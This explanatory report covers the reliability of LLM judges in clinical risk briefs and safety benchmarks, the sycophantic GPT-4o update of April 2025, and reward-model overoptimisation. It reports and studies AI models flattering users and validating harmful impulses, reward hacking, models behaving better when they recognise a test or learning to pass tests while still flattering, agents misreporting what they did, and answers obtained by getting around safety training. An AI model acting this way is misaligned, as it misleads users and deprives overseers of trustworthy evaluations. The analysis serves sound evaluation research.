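Clegg and colleagues object first to undefined terms. For the correctness score, the judge must check whether statements are "factually supported" and "penalise" inaccurate ones, but the instructions don't define support or set the size of the penalty. If a brief says that a patient has no stent and the record shows one, the judge could deduct a tenth of a perfect correctness score, which is 2 points, or half of it, which is 10. A pilot study, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, found that judges often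 confused or misapplied their criteria.

The judge's arithmetic is also uncertain. When the researchers asked how the judge calculated coverage, the model gave the formula as matched items divided by total items. But the judge's prompt, which an LLM had written, contained no such formula. Even with the formula in the prompt, a model may produce a plausible number without doing the division. Current models rarely get such simple arithmetic wrong, but a safety case needs evidence that the calculation took place.

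The formula is ambiguous. Clegg and colleagues call coverage a Jaccard index, which divides the number of matches by the number of distinct items across the two lists. If the specialist lists ten risks, the anaesthetist lists twelve and eight match, the share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists is 8/10, or 0.8, while the Jaccard index is 8/14, or 0.57. In this example, the choice of formula changes the total by almost 7 points.

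Synonyms are harder. In the demonstration, the anaesthetist agent rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as "SpO₂", and the judge had to recognise that these are the same. Developers can make the agents use a fixed vocabulary, but they can't impose it on years of letters from different hospitals. They could supply a list of synonyms, but would then have to show by testing that the model uses it.

A judge can also explain its score, but Clegg and colleagues don't accept the explanation as evidence, because a model can describe a careful calculation it never carried out. The extracts from the record are better evidence because a person can check them, although the researchers found them hard to match with the briefs.

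Their last objection is that soft scores can mask critical ones. Correctness, for example, applies only to the risks in the brief, so a brief can score perfectly even if it leaves out a risk. Soft scores can also raise false alarms. An anaesthetist who reads "low oxygen" knows what to do, so deducting points for omitting the exact figure would not make the patient safer.

### Moving part of the judgement into code

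Clegg and colleagues conclude that such judges need explicit definitions, traceable evidence and calculations that always give the same result. In practice, this means using ordinary code for whatever engineers can specify and the judge for the rest. Code can add up the score, apply the cap and compare a potassium reading with 6.0, but the judge still has to read the free text and decide whether two phrases mean the same thing.

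This remedy answers the objection about arithmetic and forces developers to define their terms. But it doesn't help the man with the scanned letter. Code would calculate his score as 94 every time, because the mistake is in the lists the code receives.

Evidence from a related task suggests that omissions need a different kind of check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from some notes of medical consultations and added or altered facts in others. LLM judges then scored each flawed note and its intact version against the transcript. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50 per cent. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) likewise found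 judges close to chance at telling complete answers to medical questions from incomplete ones.

Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking whether each was in the note. Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent caught 20.6 per cent of the notes with an omission. Averaging the same checks into a coverage score caught only 7.6 per cent at the same rate of false alarms, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. The York coverage score is also an average, while a gate works like the rule that flags a note for any missing critical fact.

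Even that rule caught only about 40 per cent of critical omissions in the full test. When Fox and colleagues tried it on real notes, it flagged 22 per cent of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong.

For a known hazard like bleomycin, developers could check the record directly instead of comparing briefs. Code would first search the medication list for the drug and for combinations that contain it. A judge would then read the letters and determine only whether the patient has ever had bleomycin. It would reply "yes", "no" or "unclear" and include a quotation. Code would check that the quotation is in the record, and would alert the anaesthetist unless the answer was "no".

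Judges seem to be good at such narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked judges that did small tasks, such as finding a diagnosis in a list. At least 95 per cent of what the judges reported was correct, and they found at least 96 per cent of what they should have. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* divides the work in a similar way. Doctors choose three facts that a summary must contain, and ten LLMs vote on whether each is there.

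The narrow question also has ground truth, which "is this a good risk brief?" mostly lacks. A hospital could collect 300 records of patients known to have had the drug, covering all the usual ways of mentioning it. If the system found the mention in every record, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100.

Each hazard needs its own question, and false alarms add up. With 200 questions and a 1 per cent false alarm rate per question, about 87 per cent of patients would trigger at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The anaesthetist would soon stop paying attention. A list of questions also can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) tries to avoid writing a list by training a detector on the facts that clinicians included in past summaries. The detector identified these facts better than an LLM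 judge did, but because it learns from clinicians, it may also learn to ignore what they usually overlook.

### The case for using a judge anyway

Experts can't read everything that AI systems now write, so without a judge there is often no check at all. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that assessed a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes. The judge's scores agreed closely with the physicians' scores.

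People also miss things. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers planted. Clinic staff reading records in a hurry could easily overlook "BEP" too.

The best evidence from surgical care comes from a Mayo Clinic study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge for Evaluating Perioperative Patient Questions* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), which tested a judge on 1,285 answers that an AI assistant had given to patients before or after surgery. The judge followed a decision tree with written definitions and could consult approved medical guidance. It put 93.1 per cent of the answers in the same category as the physicians. The physicians considered 357 answers wrong, and the judge passed 35 of these. Wrong answers made up 28 per cent of all the answers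 but only 4 per cent of those the judge passed, so the judge would be a useful filter.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of LLM judges agreed with expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Median agreement with experts was 83 per cent in the 13 that reported it. Agreement depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time, but with the majority only 51 per cent.

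These results support using judges for tasks like those studied, but they don't necessarily apply to the York clinic, where the judge compares two briefs and the dangerous error may be a fact missing from both. Collaco and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best judge matched clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. For the York judge, that would mean five validations, plus a test of how often the agents miss the same critical fact.

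A judge may also weaken the human check. Clegg and colleagues imagine an anaesthetist who assumes that a brief approved by several agents contains no critical omissions. Like Uber's operator in Tempe, that anaesthetist would be the last safeguard behind a system that usually works.

### LLMs as assessors of safety arguments

Engineers have also proposed using LLMs to work on safety cases themselves. In a 2025 NASA memorandum, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on this. Seven proposed using LLMs to generate all or part of an argument, six to find defeaters, and four to translate parts of arguments into formal logic.

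Only eight of the works tested how effective this was, and Graydon and Lehman found the tests weak. Some asked the model questions about notation that online manuals answer. Others tested whether it could reproduce what people had written. In one, an LLM looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of those that people had identified. But the published examples were small and older than the models, which may have seen them in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that the tools work, and called them "experimental".

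They also doubt that human oversight solves the problem. Supervising a machine's argument is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people supervise. They suggest comparing LLMs with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. UL 4600 already includes similar prompt lists.

Some of the memorandum's scepticism about what LLMs can do is out of date, but better models don't fix a badly designed test. *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (NRIC, 2026) describes a more recent trial at the US National Reactor Innovation Center in which AI helped draft a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis. NASA recommends in its software guidance that projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless they have a documented safety case for it.

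A better test would use arguments with known flaws, like those in SMIRK's safety case. The results of Fox and colleagues suggest that an LLM would easily find the changed limit for image sequences, because it can compare the two numbers. It would be more likely to overlook the missing check on the construction worker, because that flaw is an omission. SMIRK is public, though, so testers would have to plant similar flaws in safety cases that the model could not have seen.

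## LLM judges that score safety benchmarks

Before releasing a language model, a developer typically runs it on safety benchmarks, which are fixed collections of requests that a safe model should refuse or handle with care. The runs can produce tens of thousands of answers, more than people have time to read, so an LLM judge labels each answer harmful or harmless. The percentage labeled harmful is part of the evidence for or against release.

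A benchmark judge controls nothing, so its errors harm people only indirectly. If it overlooks harmful answers, a developer may release a model that gives such answers to millions of people, just as a faulty sensor in a crash-test dummy may lead a manufacturer to sell a dangerous car. The York judge's errors can do harm sooner, because a patient may suffer the same morning it approves a bad risk brief.

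### RAND's stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program from RAND for testing LLM judges. The program takes answers from a benchmark, has a language model edit them, and checks whether the judge gives each edited answer the expected verdict. Most of the edits should leave the verdict unchanged. They add blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrase the answer, or change its length but not its content. The rule that these edits shouldn't change the verdict is only a partial specification, like the invariances for pedestrian detectors. The program therefore also rewrites answers so that the correct label changes, in which case the judge's verdict should change too. In another test, the program gives the judge the same unedited answer several times.

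Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Of the benchmarks they used, HarmBench contains many kinds of harmful requests, and FORTRESS focuses on threats to national security and public safety. PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6, isn't a safety benchmark, but it shows how judges perform when scoring on a scale. A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains harmful tasks for models to carry out with software tools. The table shows the judges' average scores on the first three.

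| Change to the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated judging) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout (three tests) | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Shorter | – | 73% | 48% |
| Label reversed | 63% | 50% | – |

Changes in layout degraded the judges' scoring more than paraphrasing did on HarmBench and PERSUADE, but paraphrasing degraded it more on FORTRESS. Models format their answers differently, so a judge whose scores change with layout may partly be ranking models by their formatting.

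On unedited answers (first row), the judges scored only 68 per cent on HarmBench, so the layout changes lowered their scores by 7 to 18 percentage points. On PERSUADE, the changes did not lower scores on average. Llama 4 Maverick scored 93 per cent on HarmBench answers with extra spaces but 38 per cent on unedited ones. Extra spaces can hardly make an answer easier to judge, so some of these scores probably reflect chance or flaws in the tests.

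No judge did well on every benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest and had the highest average on both safety benchmarks (74 and 79 per cent), but it scored only 53 per cent on the PERSUADE essays. The judges' essay grades were closer than the scores suggest, because any grade except the expected one counts as wrong. On essays that a model had written to fit each grade, the judges were off by only 0.2 to 0.5 of a grade on average.

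The samples were also very small, with ten answers per test on FORTRESS and most of PERSUADE, and apparently 15 on HarmBench. A judge that gets eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent.

Other models wrote and checked the test items. GPT-4o mini edited the answers, and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether the edits had worked. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own edits. People then reviewed the items for these three benchmarks and changed none. On FORTRESS, the judges recognised only half of the reversed labels. They may have missed real violations, but GPT-4o mini may also have been too reluctant to write a properly dangerous answer, in which case the judges were right to keep their verdict.

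### Planted violations in 16 transcripts

For AgentHarm, the program edited whole transcripts of a model carrying out a task. It planted violations of the grading rules in 16 of them, and people had to rework 14 of these by hand, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with the editing. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 87.5 per cent correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 68.75 per cent correctly. (It stood in for Sonnet, whose explanations often contradicted its scores.)

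These percentages represent 14 and 11 of 16 cases, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 64 to 97 per cent and 44 to 86 per cent, overlap widely. All the judges saw the same transcripts, which makes the comparison a little more precise. But even if Opus missed the same two violations as another judge and three more, there would be a one in four chance of all three extra misses falling on the same judge if the two were equally good. The test therefore doesn't show that Opus is the worse judge. It also doesn't show that the other three are good, since any of them could be missing a third of all violations.

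Gemini wrongly flagged four of another 16 transcripts, which had been edited to comply with the rules. The other judges wrongly flagged one each. A panel of the best three judges did no better overall than GPT-4o or Llama alone.

Some transcripts also lack the evidence a judge needs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that reads only the transcript can't see the files or databases the agent changed. If an agent reports that it deleted only temporary files, someone has to look at the disk to confirm this. Some newer judges can run such checks, but in the survey's comparison their improvement over ordinary judges was uneven.

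### How well judges agree with people

Studies that compare judges with human labels have reached very different results. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges on 534 examples of problems such as harmful advice, personal data and factual errors. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with the labels. But one person wrote all the labels, so the study shows only that these models can apply that person's reading of the criteria.

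*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels, on answers models gave when researchers tried to get around their safety training. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance and depended heavily on which model had written the answer. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the low accuracy partly reflects the lack of easy cases. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful answers that first judge missed. The results are still good evidence that a judge can do well on one set of answers and badly on another.

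### Correcting the flagged rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. The flagged answers are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

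true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 4 per cent of a model's answers, and the developer will release the model only if at most 2 per cent are harmful. If the specificity is 0.98, the true rate is 0.02/0.78, or 2.6 per cent, and the model fails. If it is 0.97, the true rate is 0.01/0.77, or 1.3 per cent, and the model passes. At 0.96, every flag could be a false alarm. Small changes in specificity can change the decision because nearly all the answers are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces about as many flags on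 harmless answers as the judge raises on harmful ones.

Measuring specificity so precisely takes a lot of labelling. If a judge wrongly flags four of 200 answers that people labelled harmless, its specificity could be anywhere from about 0.95 to 0.995, and the corrected rate could be from zero to more than 4 per cent. About 3,000 labelled harmless answers would narrow the corrected rate to between 1.9 and 3.2 per cent, ignoring any uncertainty about sensitivity. Studies often use far fewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, using a specificity estimated from three errors in 94 labelled pairs.

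When harm is this rare, the developer may do better without the judge. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate in the first case needs about 50 per cent more human labels than direct human labelling of a simple random sample to reach the same precision. They also tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none beat direct human labelling, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

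A better use of the judge is to choose which answers people read. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 400. About 205 of these are harmful if the specificity is 0.98, and about 104 if it is 0.97, so people who read all 400 will know which case applies. They also need to read a random sample of the other 9,600 to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed.

### When the error rates change

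The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the validation set as on the answers it scores. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the two sets contain different shares of harmful answers, because sensitivity depends only on the harmful answers and specificity only on the harmless ones. But it fails if the answers change in a way that alters the judge's error rates.

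For example, a developer might validate the judge above on an old model, with a specificity of 0.98, and then use it on a new one. Suppose 2 per cent of the new model's answers are harmful, but the judge catches only 40 per cent of these because they open with an apology and a warning. It then flags 2.8 per cent of all answers, and the correction turns this into 1.0 per cent, half the true rate. This concern is realistic because, in an earlier experiment cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, adding an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent.

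*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with real data in which an LLM judge graded two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. A shared correction divides the difference in raw scores by this sum minus 1. The correction apparently used Qwen's sum, which made the difference, already in the wrong direction, 2.6 times as large.

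Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. The best method Fiedler tried starts from human labels of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It put Gemma ahead by about 15 points, but its interval still excluded the true figure.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and checking whether they differ. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge was not clearly better at grading one than the other, but applying the same correction to both still put Gemma 9 points behind, and the gap looked reliable.

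A developer can instead report a range for the true rate. If the sensitivity might be from 0.40 to 0.80 and the specificity from 0.97 to 0.98, a flagged rate of 4 per cent means a true rate between 1.3 and 5.3 per cent. If the limit is 2 per cent, this range isn't enough evidence to release the model.

### From the benchmark to actual use

A release decision also depends on whether a better benchmark score means less harm in use. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a judge's agreement with people can't establish this. The developer needs a record of how each past change to the product affected both the benchmark score and the outcome for users. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its errors only shrink the measured difference between them. With the figures above, a real improvement of 2 points would appear as 1.6. If its accuracy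 differs between versions, an improvement can look like a deterioration, or the reverse.

Schultzberg tried this on 183 past changes from a public archive of online experiments. The preliminary measure predicted the outcome so poorly that the proposed decision rule approved none of the changes without a live test. Safety benchmarks are probably harder to check this way because serious harms are rare and may come to light late. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in use.

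A developer who stops running live tests on changes that score well can no longer tell when good scores stop predicting good outcomes. Schultzberg proposes testing a random selection of these changes. For changes that could cause serious harm, a gradual release with close monitoring seems a safer way to get the same information.

### When people disagree about harm

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the labels, or that a fixed procedure settles any disagreement. Disagreement among people is a separate problem from judge error, because where careful people disagree, there may be no right answer to compare the judge's with.

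Pedestrian detection only occasionally requires someone to decide what to count, as with the wheelchairs in nuScenes, but labelling harmful answers requires it constantly. The labelling rules in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for instance, count an answer as harmful if the model tries to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A developer concerned only with usable instructions would count fewer answers as harmful, and both rules are reasonable.

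*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Researchers usually defend an LLM judge's validity by showing that it agrees with human ratings, but this is weak evidence if the ratings themselves are inconsistent.

SummEval is a collection of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had LLM judges rate the summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ended at 3, 5, 10 or 100. One study used its own definition of fluency, and another used none. A high correlation between the human and LLM ratings therefore doesn't show that they measure the same quality.

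Making raters choose a single label can also hide disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating tasks in which more than one rating is reasonable. The nurse's table of painkiller doses fits this description. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters consider it harmful, 30 consider it harmless, and 40 think either label is reasonable. If the raters must choose and those 40 all pick "harmless", the vote is 70 to 30 for harmless. If they all pick "harmful", the vote is 70 to 30 for harmful, though nobody's opinion has changed. A judge can therefore score well because it picks the same label as the raters in doubtful cases, while an equally capable judge that picks the other label looks unreliable.

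Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. The developer then sets a rule, such as treating an answer as harmful if at least half the raters selected that label. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial LLMs as judges of toxic online comments, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one their method picked. The size of that gap depends on their standard of performance, but the comparison shows that the form of the question put to raters can change which judge a developer chooses.

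Disagreement over what counts as harmful can also affect the result more than the correction for judge error. If 3 per cent of a model's answers are as doubtful as the painkiller table, counting them all as harmful rather than harmless raises the harmful rate by 3 points. That is more than twice the effect of changing the judge's specificity from 0.98 to 0.97. The developer has to choose a rule and publish it, or report the rate under both rules.

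### Checking judges without human labels

Human labels are expensive as well as inconsistent, so some researchers test judges without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two checks. A judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and should prefer the same answer each time. Its preferences among six answers to a question should also form a ranking, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C.

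The best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model. Human raters were inconsistent in about a third of complex comparisons. Some of this inconsistency is harmless because the answers were often close in quality. Across 13 models, the two measures of inconsistency correlated at about 0.8 with results on a benchmark that has human labels, so they are a useful warning sign. But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures.

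Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, an October paper, estimate how far to trust a single verdict. Several judges vote on which of two options is better, and the method looks for three signs of trouble:

- The panel as a whole is undecided.
- Individual judges are uncertain, or their confidence differs from what the other judges' answers would predict.
- The judges' preferences shift when the order of the options or the grading instructions change.

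The method converts each sign into a percentile *z* by comparing it with other items, and combines the three into a risk score:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

One extreme sign is enough to push the risk score close to 1. In one case, every judge chose the same wrong option, but their preferences were so sensitive to changes in presentation that the score was 0.967.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdict was wrong on 27 per cent of items on average, and on 15 per cent of items in the half with the lowest risk scores. The risk score can therefore help a developer choose which verdicts people should check first, but a verdict with a low risk score can still be wrong. None of the benchmarks was about harmful answers, so the figures may differ for those that are.

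Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict if the judges share a bias. If they all confidently miss the same kind of harmful answer, whatever the order or the instructions, all three signs stay low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports errors of this kind. On some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. A high score may mean that the panel made a mistake, or that human reviewers would disagree about the answer too, as with the painkiller table.

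## The reward model behind GPT-4o's sycophantic update

Scoring errors distort a measurement when an LLM judge scores a benchmark, but they also change how a model behaves when a developer trains it to earn high scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

### From release to withdrawal

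*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of the update. OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write answers, rating them with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The criteria include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

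An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. These users were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

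OpenAI says some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to over-the-top validation and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In either case, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than a few people's impressions.

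The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

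OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, including the March version that the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of these people died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases.

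### The check that could have caught it

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The new reward signal trained the model to please users, and the A/B test measured whether users were pleased. Flattery raised both the reward and the test results, so the good test results were not independent evidence.

A test for sycophancy would have been independent. OpenAI's release tests did not include one, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. One kind of test needs no definition of a good answer. The tester submits the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checks whether the model's assessment changes. This tests for an invariance, like those used for pedestrian detectors. If the old model favoured the user's plan in 10 per cent of 200 pairs and the new one in 25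 per cent, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems based on expert judgement, even when A/B results look good. This last commitment matters most for problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

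The next main model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes OpenAI's early live measurements, in which sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paid users. It also raises the worry that pressure against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. A sycophancy test is good evidence only as long as the model hasn't learned in training to pass it while still flattering people.

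### How a reward model learns from pairs

OpenAI has not explained how it turned thumbs into scores. The usual method is to train a reward model on pairs of answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula:

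P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A, and a lead of 3 predicts 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

over all the pairs. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, this penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13.

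Developers then use the scores to improve another model's answers. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer changes the model itself, so that answers with high scores become more likely. To stop it from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty for drift:

objective = average score − λ × KL

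The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### How selection multiplies a rare error

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a model's possible outputs are bad but receive top scores. With one random output per prompt, the user gets a bad one once in 1,000 times. With best-of-n sampling, a single bad output among the candidates is enough, because its score beats the others. The chance of this is

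1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The last column of the table gives the number of random outputs a tester would have to label, without finding any such error, to show by the rule of three that the user gets a bad output less than 1 per cent of the time.

| Candidates per prompt | Chance of at least one bad output | Error-free labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 4,800 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
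| 1,000 | 63% | 300,000 |

A reward model's error rate on random outputs is much less informative because training or sampling searches for outputs with high scores, including mistakenly high ones. Perception rarely has this problem, since nobody chooses a pedestrian detector's images based on the scores it gives them. The search is closer to the deliberate attacks that ISO 21448 leaves out, except that nobody intends harm.

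Ordinary accuracy counts all of a reward model's errors equally, but scoring a bad answer too high is usually worse than scoring a good one too low. Optimizing against the reward model tends to turn up the overrated bad answers, while underrating a good answer usually does little harm because another good answer can score highest instead.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. This model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those choices. They then optimised a language model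 against each small reward model and measured how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small reward model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, using *d* for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score. The constant α describes the early benefit, and β describes how quickly the damage builds up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once either curve falls below zero, the optimised model has a lower gold score than the original. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results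 for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped being useful. They reach this conclusion because random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so optimizing harder is less efficient but still improves quality.

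This problem was smaller for larger reward models and for those trained on more data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the possibility that people's choices don't reflect what they want or what is good for them. This seems to be largely what happened with the GPT-4o update. The trial users liked the answers, so a reward model could have predicted their ratings perfectly and still have taught the model to flatter. More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected the flattery.

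### When low error is no guarantee

A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a low average error guarantees little about *regret*. Regret is the quality lost by optimising the learned scores instead of the true ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results.

For any error level ε and regret L, if a way of answering has a regret of at least L and all the outputs it ever produces make up less than ε of the data used to measure the error, then some reward model has an average error below ε and still ranks this way of answering as optimal. One such model gives those outputs the highest possible score and every other output its true score. No single error exceeds 1 on this scale, so the average stays below ε.

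Fluri and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every possible output. The simplest case is a single choice among outputs that each make up at least a share *q* of the data. If the average error is ε, the regret is then at most ε/*q*. With ten equally common outputs and an average error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.1. A language model can write so many different answers that *q* is tiny, so the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the regret.

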